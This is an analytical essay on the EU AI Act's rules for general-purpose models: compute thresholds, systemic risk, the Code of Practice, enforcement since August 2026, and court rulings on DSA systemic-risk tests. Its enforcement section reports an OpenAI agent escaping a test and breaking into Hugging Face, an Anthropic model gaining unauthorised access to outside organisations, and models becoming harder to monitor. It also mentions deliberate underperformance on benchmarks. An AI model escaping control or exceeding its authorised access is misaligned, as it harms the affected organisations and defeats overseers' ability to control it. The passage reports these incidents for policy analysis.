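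The final rule applies only to outside modifiers because the original provider already has duties throughout the model's life. In the Commission's view, that life begins with the main training run, and anything the same provider later does to the model is further development of the same model. The provider must keep its documentation up to date, so it does not need to be treated as the provider of a new model. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, and under the guidelines this deadline still applies if they develop the model further. A developer could therefore retrain such a model heavily in 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply.

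The one-third rule is less clear when modifications accumulate. Suppose that a model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and another company modifies it three times, using 3 × 10²³ each time. Each modification is 30% of the original and together they amount to 90%. The guidelines do not say whether to add them up, and there are at least three ways to do the sum:

- If each modification counts separately against the first model, the company never becomes a provider.
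- If the modifications are added together, it becomes one at the second, when the total reaches 60%.
- If each new version becomes the "original" for the next, the shares fall from 30% to 23% and then 19%, and the company again escapes.

Adding the modifications together makes most sense when a single company makes them all, because otherwise it could avoid the rule by dividing one large training run into three. The AI Office could also justify this under the guidelines, since the test is whether the model has changed significantly and the one-third figure is only an indication. Adding them together is harder to justify if three unrelated companies each make one modification. None of them has added more than 30% of the original training, and the first developer has no duty to document the others' training. The final model may have had almost twice the original training without anyone having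 to account for the added data.

Compute may also be the wrong thing to measure here. A short round of training on a few well-chosen examples can remove a model's safeguards, while a much longer round may only make it better at Finnish. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes measuring changes in behaviour instead. That is closer to what the Commission says it cares about, but a modifier would have to test the model before and after the change, and someone would have to decide how much change is significant.

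### ESM3, a protein model that may be dangerous but not general

ESM3 is a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. The models work with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function. A user supplies the parts they know and the model predicts the rest. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, is available only through an online service with safety filters, but researchers can download the smallest, with 1.4 billion, and run it themselves.

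Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that ESM3 poses a risk the Act was meant to address. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Recital 110 of the Act mentions biological risks and lower barriers to developing weapons. Annex XIII, which lists criteria for designating systemic-risk models, gives biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs. But the Commission can designate a model only if it is general-purpose.

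One can reasonably argue from the Act's text that ESM3 is a general-purpose AI model. It has more than a billion parameters, and other software can use its results. It can generate new protein sequences, predict structures, find a sequence to fit a given structure and identify what a protein does. Article 3(63) requires "distinct tasks" but does not say that they must come from different fields.

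The guidelines support the opposite reading. The Commission chose language because a model can use it "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason", which suggests it meant human language, not amino acids. Its list of specialised models also includes those for "physical systems". Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 is not meaningfully regulated at present. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, had already complained that highly capable biological models were escaping the rules even though they may pose greater biosecurity risks than the models the Act regulates.

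Qureshi and colleagues' figures for the smallest version are inconsistent. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, but the Commission's formula gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹ for the 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens they report. Their compute figure probably belongs to the largest version, for which the same formula gives 4.5 × 10²³. If so, the smallest version, the downloadable model that worries them most because nobody can filter its use, fails both the compute test and the language test. Removing the language requirement, as they suggest, would then not be enough to make it count as general-purpose.

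Scientists also disagree about the danger. Qureshi and colleagues cite work by Aidan Peppin and others, who think that current biological tools are unlikely to increase real-world risk. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their own ratings of the seven steps are subjective, and their model combines major obstacles, such as obtaining materials and laboratory access, into a single step.

A more basic objection is that a dangerous model is not necessarily a general one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) similarly describes generality as the range of tasks a model performs, not its capability relative to its contemporaries. Most people would probably call a model that works only with proteins specialised. If variety within one field were enough, a weather model that forecasts rain, wind and sea ice might be general-purpose too. Annex XIII's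 reference to biological sequences makes sense even if ESM3 isn't general-purpose, since it could apply to a general language model that can also read and write DNA.

The narrower reading fits the words "general purpose" better, even though it leaves out a risk that legislators clearly had in mind. The most direct solution would be to amend the Act to let the Commission designate a model for its risks without first finding it general. Qureshi and colleagues consider an amendment robust but slow, and would prefer that the Commission read Article 3(63) broadly, designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines. They also suggest using export controls and the EU's proposed law on biotechnology. The European Parliament and Council left Article 3(63) unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026.

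### Where the model ends and the system begins

A language model on its own is a large file of numbers with instructions for using them. Recital 97 says that a model needs further components, "for example a user interface", to become an AI system. Besides an interface, a chatbot may include hidden instructions, a search tool, content filters and an adapter (a small set of extra trained parameters that changes how the model behaves). The Act does not say which of these count as part of the model.

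*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, many of which simply describe a model as part of a system. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that everything else is part of the system. Under this definition, a filter or hidden instruction is part of the system, while an adapter seems to be part of the model because it consists of trained parameters.

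The distinction can decide who is to blame. In China, the developers of the app AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material, and the court attributed the fault to the components they had built around the model, not to the model itself. The problem was different in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, partly over the personal data used in training. OpenAI restored the service after adding information for users, but the underlying model may still have contained the data.

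The distinction between model and system also helps decide which authority acts. The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most systems. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office generally also supervises a system if its provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider. The distinction therefore matters most when one company builds on another's model. If a start-up's chatbot gives dangerous advice, a national authority may have to work out whether the fault lies in the start-up's instructions or in the underlying model, which the authority has no power to regulate.

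A company can also become responsible for a model it did not make. Suppose an American developer clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU, and a start-up builds the model into an app and sells it there anyway. The European Commission would treat the start-up as the model's provider, so the start-up would have to summarise training content it may never have seen.

### Whether compute and modality measure generality

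Anyone with the training records can do the calculation for this test in a few minutes, and two people with the same records should get similar answers. A company can also do it before training begins, when no one can yet test what the model will be able to do. This matters because many of the companies that need to know their status are small. But providers of ordinary general-purpose models do not have to notify the AI Office, so one that wrongly decides it is below the threshold may go unnoticed unless it has published its figures or someone asks for them.

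Training compute measures how much training a model has had, not how varied its abilities are, so a transcription model and a chatbot can have the same training compute. The modality requirement does much to distinguish both from chess and weather models, but it can't distinguish them from each other, so the Commission needs its exception for narrow models.

The opposite error, in which a versatile model falls below the threshold, is harder to correct because the company has less reason to look for it. Model A may be an example. Its size and training data match those of Phi-3-mini, which Microsoft released in 2024 as a general language model. Phi-3-mini answered about 69% of the questions in a test covering 57 subjects. A developer can also save compute through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The compute used to train the larger model does not count toward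 the threshold, so the small model can gain much of the larger model's versatility while using far less of the compute that counts. As these techniques improve, a growing number of general models will fall below a fixed threshold, although cheaper chips may push other models above it.

A more direct alternative for the Commission was to measure generality itself, as Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) proposed in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, another study for the Joint Research Centre. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, which presents the same approach, covers four areas: attention, comprehension, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The method tests how demanding a task the model can handle in each area, then combines the results into one score. This would probably exclude the transcriber and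 include a capable small chatbot without exceptions. But researchers would have to defend the choice of areas and the way of combining them, and regulators would still have to decide what score is "significant". In April 2025 the AI Office considered such tests too immature to form reliable criteria. The final guidelines leave open the possibility of using them later.

A rough test is defensible for the ordinary duties. If it wrongly includes a narrow model, the provider has some extra paperwork, and if it misses a small general model, the harm may be slight. But a model must also count as general-purpose before the much heavier duties on systemic risk can apply. If the test wrongly excludes a dangerous model, the AI Office may be unable to act, however strong the evidence of danger.

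## "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have additional duties under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, they must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, test it by attacking it, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. Open-source developers lose their exemptions if their model has systemic risk.

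The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the risk that one institution's failure could bring down others. The AI Act applies the term to individual models, and a model can be classified as having systemic risk before anyone outside the company that developed it has used it.

### From a kind of harm to a number

Point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3* defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

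Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act does not define "most advanced" or limit how many models can qualify at once. Article 51 creates a rebuttable presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Each step of the Act's test concerns something different. Point 65 defines systemic risk by harm to people and markets. Point 64 compares a model with its competitors, and a model could come first in every test without endangering anyone. The presumption depends on the amount of computation used to train the model, which is the only part of the test that a company can check from its own records.

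Lawyers disagree about whether advanced capabilities are enough to classify a model as having systemic risk. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that a model must also pose an actual systemic risk, because otherwise a very advanced model with near-perfect safeguards would be classified too. But Article 51 requires classification of any model with high-impact capabilities. A provider can still avoid classification by proving that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, so the disagreement is largely about the burden of proof.

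### "Specific" risks and the "Union market"

Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings of the word "specific". Under the first, a risk is a category, such as cyberattacks or disinformation. Older models can help with both, so hardly any risk would be specific to the most advanced models.

On the second reading, the level of risk has to be specific to the most advanced models. Help with making a biological weapon would qualify if these models gave much more help than older ones did. On the third reading, a risk only has to arise from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if many other models share them. Writing fluent text is such an ability, so large-scale discrimination and false information could count as systemic risks.

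Hacker and colleagues prefer the third reading but conclude that the second fits the law best. The Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models, and recital 110 describes systemic risks as growing with capability.

Under the second reading, a danger stops being systemic once ordinary models catch up, because it is no longer specific to the most advanced ones, even if it is as great as before. A model can also drop out of the category because a competitor released a better one. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem" and add that the boundary blurs whenever progress slows and many models perform about equally well. They also point to serious harm from models that were never near the frontier, such as image generators that undress people in photographs. EU legislators dealt with those generators separately, through the 2026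 prohibition.

Their other main objection is to the words "Union market". Someone could read these as referring only to economic interests, partly because the Act's legal basis is the EU's power to harmonise the internal market. Under that reading, a model that discriminated against millions of people might pose no systemic risk unless the discrimination also affected trade. Hacker and colleagues propose a broader reading. They argue that the EU market is a legal creation with fundamental rights built into it, so harming those rights also harms the market.

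The broad reading has some support in the text, because point 65 lists harm to fundamental rights among the harms that can affect the market. Hacker and colleagues concede that this is not conclusive, since someone still has to show a market impact. The European Commission, in its published questions and answers, explains systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact, without requiring any effect on the market.

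In the longer term, Hacker and colleagues want legislators to separate the definition of systemic risk from the decision about which companies must manage it. An amended Act would define the risk by the harm it could do, whichever model it came from. A separate clause would limit the heavy duties to models above a certain compute, benchmark score, release date or company size, and would describe this limit as a practical choice to spare small firms and save enforcement resources. The change would not by itself bring more models under the rules. But exempting a model just below the threshold would no longer imply that it is harmless, and a model would not lose its systemic-risk status merely because a competitor overtook it.

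### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. The notice can be due months before release. Large training runs take considerable planning, so a company knows in advance how much compute it will use, according to Recital 112 (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu). Early notice matters most for open-source models, because the developer cannot take a model back once people have downloaded it.

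With the notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands. *Article 52* contains no express procedure for removing the classification from a model that later becomes outdated. Providers can ask for a reassessment six months after a decision, but only if the Commission designated the model individually. A model that was among the best in 2023 may therefore keep its classification under the presumption after it no longer fits point 64.

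Designation is the procedure for models that the presumption misses. The Commission can start it alone or after an alert from its scientific panel, and must consider the criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. These include:

- the number of parameters, and the size or quality of the training data;
- training compute, or a combination of estimates of the cost, time and energy that training required;
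- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- benchmark results, and how autonomously the model can act;
- the number of users, with a presumption of high market impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Annex XIII lists criteria without weights or a minimum overall score. The threshold for business users is another proxy, and a model could reach it without being especially capable. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published an external study of this criterion, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

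As of December 2026, there was no known designation or successful rebuttal, and no sign of the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish. The threshold was also unchanged. The Commission can amend it by delegated act, and must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026 still contains the original number.

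### Which models exceed 10²⁵ operations

According to Recital 111 of the Act, compute was "one of the relevant approximations" for capability when the Act entered into force in 2024. When negotiators agreed on the compute threshold in December 2023, the Commission expected it to cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large training runs, had identified more than 30 models above the threshold. In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning predicted that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. If they are right, the presumption, which was meant to identify the most advanced models, will also cover many less advanced ones.

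The threshold also misses models that are more capable than some of those it covers. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

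or a third of the threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, the two models did equally well on a broad test of knowledge, at 88.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 88.6% for Llama. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek-V3 scored 90.2% and Llama 73.8%.

Better training methods explain much of the difference. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace continued for the three years after December 2023, there were 4.5 further halvings. A developer could then match a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2023 with

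10²⁵ ÷ 2^4.5 ≈ 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Such a model would not necessarily have high-impact capabilities today, since point 64 compares it with today's most advanced models, not those of 2023. Efficiency creates a gap in the law only when a model below the threshold matches the current frontier. Efficiency is a more serious problem if the real concern is absolute danger, because a model that can help someone make a weapon does not become safer when better models exist.

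Companies can also improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power when people use it. Reasoning models do this by working through a problem at length or trying several approaches. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles in a test of abstract reasoning, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute to answer. The AI Act counts compute used to improve a model before deployment, so its training total was the same for both scores.

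Distillation weakens the link further. Suppose a company has a large model with 200 billion parameters that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and uses it to write a trillion tokens of training text for a smaller one. Writing the text takes about 4 × 10²³ operations, which count toward the smaller model's total under recital 111 as synthetic data generation. Training the smaller model, with 20 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens takes another 1.2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.6 × 10²⁴, about a sixth of the threshold, because the compute used to train the large model does not count.

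### Higher thresholds in California, New York and South Korea

Lawmakers elsewhere have mostly chosen a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which President Biden used in a 2023 executive order that his successor revoked. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has defined frontier models this way since January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that compute used for later retraining counts toward California's total.

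New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The version passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which would have addressed part of the problem left open by the EU's threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. In South Korea, a decree under the AI Basic Act uses the same threshold, but to be covered, a system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a broad risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights.

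Meta's Llama model exceeds only the EU threshold, while DeepSeek-V3 is below all the thresholds. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is above all of them, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. The EU's lower threshold is easier to defend because the provider can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. In California the threshold is part of the definition, so a developer cannot exempt a model above it by arguing that it is harmless, and the state cannot add a dangerous model below it without changing the law.

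### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for this threshold, as for the lower one, is that a company can apply it before training begins. Tests may come too late, since the full range of a model's abilities may become clear only after people start using it, as recital 111 acknowledges. A company that plans to use 3 × 10²⁵ operations knows it will need evaluators and security staff. Compute is also harder to disguise than ability. A developer could get a low benchmark score by testing its model carelessly, but it would have to falsify records to hide a large training run.

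Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve scrutiny, then use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. On this view, the fact that some models above the threshold turn out to be harmless isn't a serious objection.

Heim and Koessler assume that a closer examination follows the first filter. In the EU, rebuttal should remove harmless models and designation should add dangerous ones, but there is no known example of either. For now, the first filter in practice determines which providers have the heavier duties, so its errors matter more than their proposal allows for.

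The Commission could adjust the test in several ways. Raising the compute threshold to 10²⁶ would exclude many models that are no longer advanced, but would put it even further above efficient ones like DeepSeek-V3. Adding benchmarks, as Article 51(3) allows, would measure capability more directly, though companies could train for the benchmarks or deliberately score badly on them. A relative threshold would follow the definition more closely. Kumar and Manning considered one that covers models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and expected it to capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a company could apply it only if it knew how much compute its competitors had used, which they often keep secret.

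### Four named risks in the Code of Practice

Classification tells a provider that its model may pose systemic risks, but not which ones. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by outside experts in 2025, gives a list. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory must examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as helping someone to build a weapon;
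- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale and sophisticated attacks;
- harmful manipulation, in which someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this requirement will have much effect. During the drafting, some participants wanted the code to focus on extreme dangers, while others wanted equal attention to harms such as discrimination, which affect people now but whose cost is harder for companies to estimate. The code's list of named risks largely reflects the first group's view. Discrimination and false information can still count as systemic risks under the general search, but the provider decides whether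 they do.

A later European Commission press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), mentions "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four named risks. A press release cannot add to the code, but this one suggests that the AI Office would not accept a risk assessment that ignored rights altogether.

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the full code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

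### What providers decide for themselves

For each risk, a signatory describes how the harm could come about, evaluates the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with its own acceptance criteria. For the four named risks, these criteria must be measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one the model has not reached. A tier for cyber offence might be the ability to find unknown flaws in widely used software. The signatory must add a safety margin for uncertainty, and may release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

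The code does not set an acceptable level of risk, but it is more specific about how a company should organise itself. One commitment requires providers to allocate four responsibilities, which the European Commission lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. An inspector can check fairly easily whether somebody holds each responsibility, but judging whether a capability tier is strict enough requires an opinion about how much danger society should tolerate.

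Small choices in an evaluation can decide the outcome. Suppose that two companies test the same model on finding software flaws, that it succeeds in 10% of attempts, and that both have decided not to release a model that finds more than half of the flaws. The first company allows one attempt per flaw, gets a result of 10% and releases the model. The second allows twenty attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of finding a given flaw at least once is

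1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%,

so the second company keeps the model back. Its method is more realistic, because an attacker would not stop after one failure. The code pushes providers in this direction by requiring them to test with the resources that a realistic attacker would have. But the provider estimates those resources.

The provider also chooses which scenarios to model, how large a safety margin to set and when it has tested enough. It can test less if it shows that its model is similarly safe to one that has already passed. Outside evaluators must normally take part, but a provider that cannot find qualified ones may go ahead without them.

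Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that these decisions are the main gap in enforcement. Providers take positions on what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but they do not have to disclose them as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The criticism is somewhat too strong for companies that have signed the code, because they must justify their acceptance criteria to the AI Office in their safety frameworks and model reports. It is fairer when applied to what the public can see, since signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

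The AI Office isn't bound by a provider's own criteria. The Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so officials could conclude that a provider followed its framework and still did too little. They would then have to defend a stricter limit, possibly in court, without a number from the Act or the code to support it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and require corrective measures. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

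The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes their heading, "Simple request for information", as misleading. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, so officials must have a working idea of which companies belong in the category, even without a published list.

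The AI Office has paid particular attention to OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and requested information, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). By late November it had sent follow-up questions, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

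Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Huxiu's commentary notes that Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and that the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. If a model escapes during internal testing, its developer can therefore argue that the systemic-risk duties did not yet apply.

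That reading of the exclusion would make early notification nearly pointless, because a provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the threshold, often long before release. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. The AI Office therefore has a reasonable case that the duties cover development of a model intended for the market, but a weaker one for an experimental model that the company never meant to release. It may also matter which model was involved. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face attack, including the company's flagship, Sol. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU, the exclusion would not cover it. The Commission declined to comment on which versions were available in the EU.

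The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. It can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. Even with this help, the unit is too small to repeat every provider's tests, so it will have to rely heavily on what companies report.

That reliance is the main complaint in an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to develop ways to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. They also ask the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

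A provider's claim about compute is more basic than its claim about evaluation results, because a provider that reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations avoids the presumption of systemic risk and may never have to submit an evaluation. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model once it learns that the model exists. Outsiders can estimate a model's compute if they know its parameters and training tokens, as with DeepSeek-V3, but OpenAI has not published those figures for GPT-4 or its later main models. For such models, the AI Office would need the training records or evidence from the company that supplied the chips.

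## How courts reviewed "systemic" tests in platform and financial law

Developers have not yet challenged the AI Act's systemic-risk rules in court, but banks, insurers and online platforms have been subject to "systemic" tests for longer, and some have sued. They disputed the numbers legislators chose, how officials counted and the reasons officials gave.

### "Systemic" for a bank and for a website

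The 2010 regulation that set up the EU's financial risk watchdog defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Hacker and colleagues trace the idea to studies of the 1930s bank runs, in which failing local banks brought down others. Connections between banks therefore matter as much as their size. A smaller bank that handles everybody's payments may be more likely to bring down others than a large lender that owes little to other banks.

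The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the major economies, measures systemic importance by scoring the world's largest banks on size, interconnectedness, complexity, cross-border business and how hard they would be to replace. Each category counts for a fifth of the overall score, and a bank's score in each is roughly its share of the total for all the banks in the sample. A bank with shares of 2%, 1.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 1% averages 1.4%, or 140 basis points. A bank that scores 130 or more joins the list of global systemically important banks and must hold extra capital.

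The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, lists four groups of systemic risks: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, children and people's wellbeing. It does not define "systemic risk" itself. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million "active recipients" a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess and reduce these risks. The European Commission must designate any service that reaches this number, even if the company proves that the service is safe.

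### Zalando and the visitors it could not separate

Anyone exposed to information that a platform hosts for somebody else is an active recipient of the platform, even if they buy nothing. The fashion retailer Zalando sells its own stock alongside goods from outside sellers, and only the outside sellers' part of the business is a platform under the DSA. More than 83 million people used the site each month. Zalando attributed about 30 million of them to the platform, based on the outside sellers' share of the value of sales.

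The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, ruled for the Commission against Zalando on 3 September 2025. According to *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen outside sellers' information, so the Commission could treat all 83 million visitors as having seen it. When Zalando and an outside seller offered the same product, they shared one page, and customers saw who was selling it only after choosing a size.

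This presumption is harsh on a company that lacks the data, but Zalando's own estimate was also poor. Thirty million is about 36% of 83 million. If 36% of the items on the site came from outside sellers, a visitor who looked at just two items at random would see at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.64² ≈ 59%,

which gives 49 million people. Zalando would probably have crossed the threshold under any sensible count of exposure. The presumption matters more for a mixed service with, say, 60 million visitors and very few outside sellers.

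Zalando complained to Euronews (2025) that the lack of a common counting method led to "an incoherent, uneven application of the law". It has appealed to the Court of Justice on six grounds, including that the judges wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026).

### Amazon and size as a stand-in for risk

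Amazon had itself published a user count above 45 million, so it challenged the threshold. It used a "plea of illegality", which lets a company challenging a decision argue that the law behind it is invalid. The General Court of the European Union dismissed the case on 19 November 2025 (*Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission*).

In one argument drawn from finance, Amazon said that banks form a system because they depend on one another, but that online marketplaces do not depend on one another and so cannot cause systemic risk. The General Court answered that the DSA is about risks to society as a whole, which a single service can cause if it reaches a significant part of the population. In platform law, then, "systemic" means little more than "large-scale". Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, but while the General Court required only scale, their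 criteria also include collective harm, irreversibility and the way failures spread.

Amazon also argued that size was a bad proxy for risk, since dangerous goods are more common on small marketplaces, and that its reviews and advertisements were mostly about products, not politics. The judges replied that Amazon's own advertising rules banned political content, religious advocacy and pictures of children cycling without helmets, which suggested that such material could appear. They added that even if Amazon's checks had worked so far, a marketplace of that size could still expose many people to illegal content in future.

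It is hard to imagine evidence that would defeat this last argument, because it concerns what could happen and not how likely it is. Such an argument can succeed because, when EU judges review legislators' political, economic and social choices, they strike down only measures that are "manifestly inappropriate". The General Court found only that legislators had made no obvious mistake in thinking that shops of this size might be dangerous, not that Amazon's shop was. Academics disagree about how much more the court decided. *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act* (Stanescu, 2026) defends an earlier paper on systemic risk against a critique based on the judgment.

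Amazon suggested gentler tests, such as qualitative criteria or a presumption that companies could rebut, like the one in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria before proposing the DSA and rejected them as slow, costly and uncertain. Amazon did not dispute that they would take longer, and the judges accepted this as a sufficient reason to reject them. The judges also agreed that the duties restricted Amazon's freedom to do business, but noted that it had not estimated the cost of changing its computer systems.

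Amazon appealed, as Tar (2026) reported in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*. The Commission also appealed, although it had won. It argues that the judges should not have let Amazon use a plea of illegality against some of the DSA's provisions, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). If the Commission succeeds, designated companies will find it harder to challenge the duties that follow from designation. As of early December 2026, there was no known ruling on the Zalando or Amazon appeals.

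### TikTok, Meta and the form of a counting method

Designated services pay the Commission an annual supervision fee in proportion to their user numbers. The companies counted users in different ways, and some kept their figures or methods confidential. For the 2023 fees, the Commission therefore took data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and applied one method to every service. TikTok and Meta sued the Commission over the fees.

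In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the companies' own figures. The General Court of the European Union rejected this argument. It found that nothing in the DSA ruled out a common method and that there were good reasons to use one, since a proportional fee depends on how services compare with each other.

But the Commission had put the method for counting users in the wrong document. The DSA requires the method for setting fees to be in a delegated act, which Parliament and the Council can object to. The Commission's delegated act only listed possible sources of user data, and officials had attached the counting method to each company's fee decision. The Commission called the attachment an explanation of its reasoning, but the judges concluded from its wording, content and length, and from its application to all providers, that it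 was a general rule. They held that the method belonged in the delegated act because counting users was an "essential and indispensable element" of the fee.

The Commission also said that a detailed method would need updating from year to year. This argument did not help its case, because the DSA's recitals cite changing markets and technology as a reason to use delegated acts.

The judges annulled both companies' fee decisions on 10 September 2025 but kept them in effect for up to twelve months after the judgments became final, so the Commission did not have to refund the fees at once. A Commission spokesperson told PYMNTS that the ruling required "a purely formal correction". That is fair for the fees, since the Commission could adopt the same method again in the proper form. However, the judges also held that "active recipients" must mean the same thing throughout the DSA, so the method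 used for fees will likely come up in disputes about designation. Brandstätter (2026) wrote in August that smaller and mixed services still had no clear method to rely on (*EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*).

### ChatGPT as a search engine

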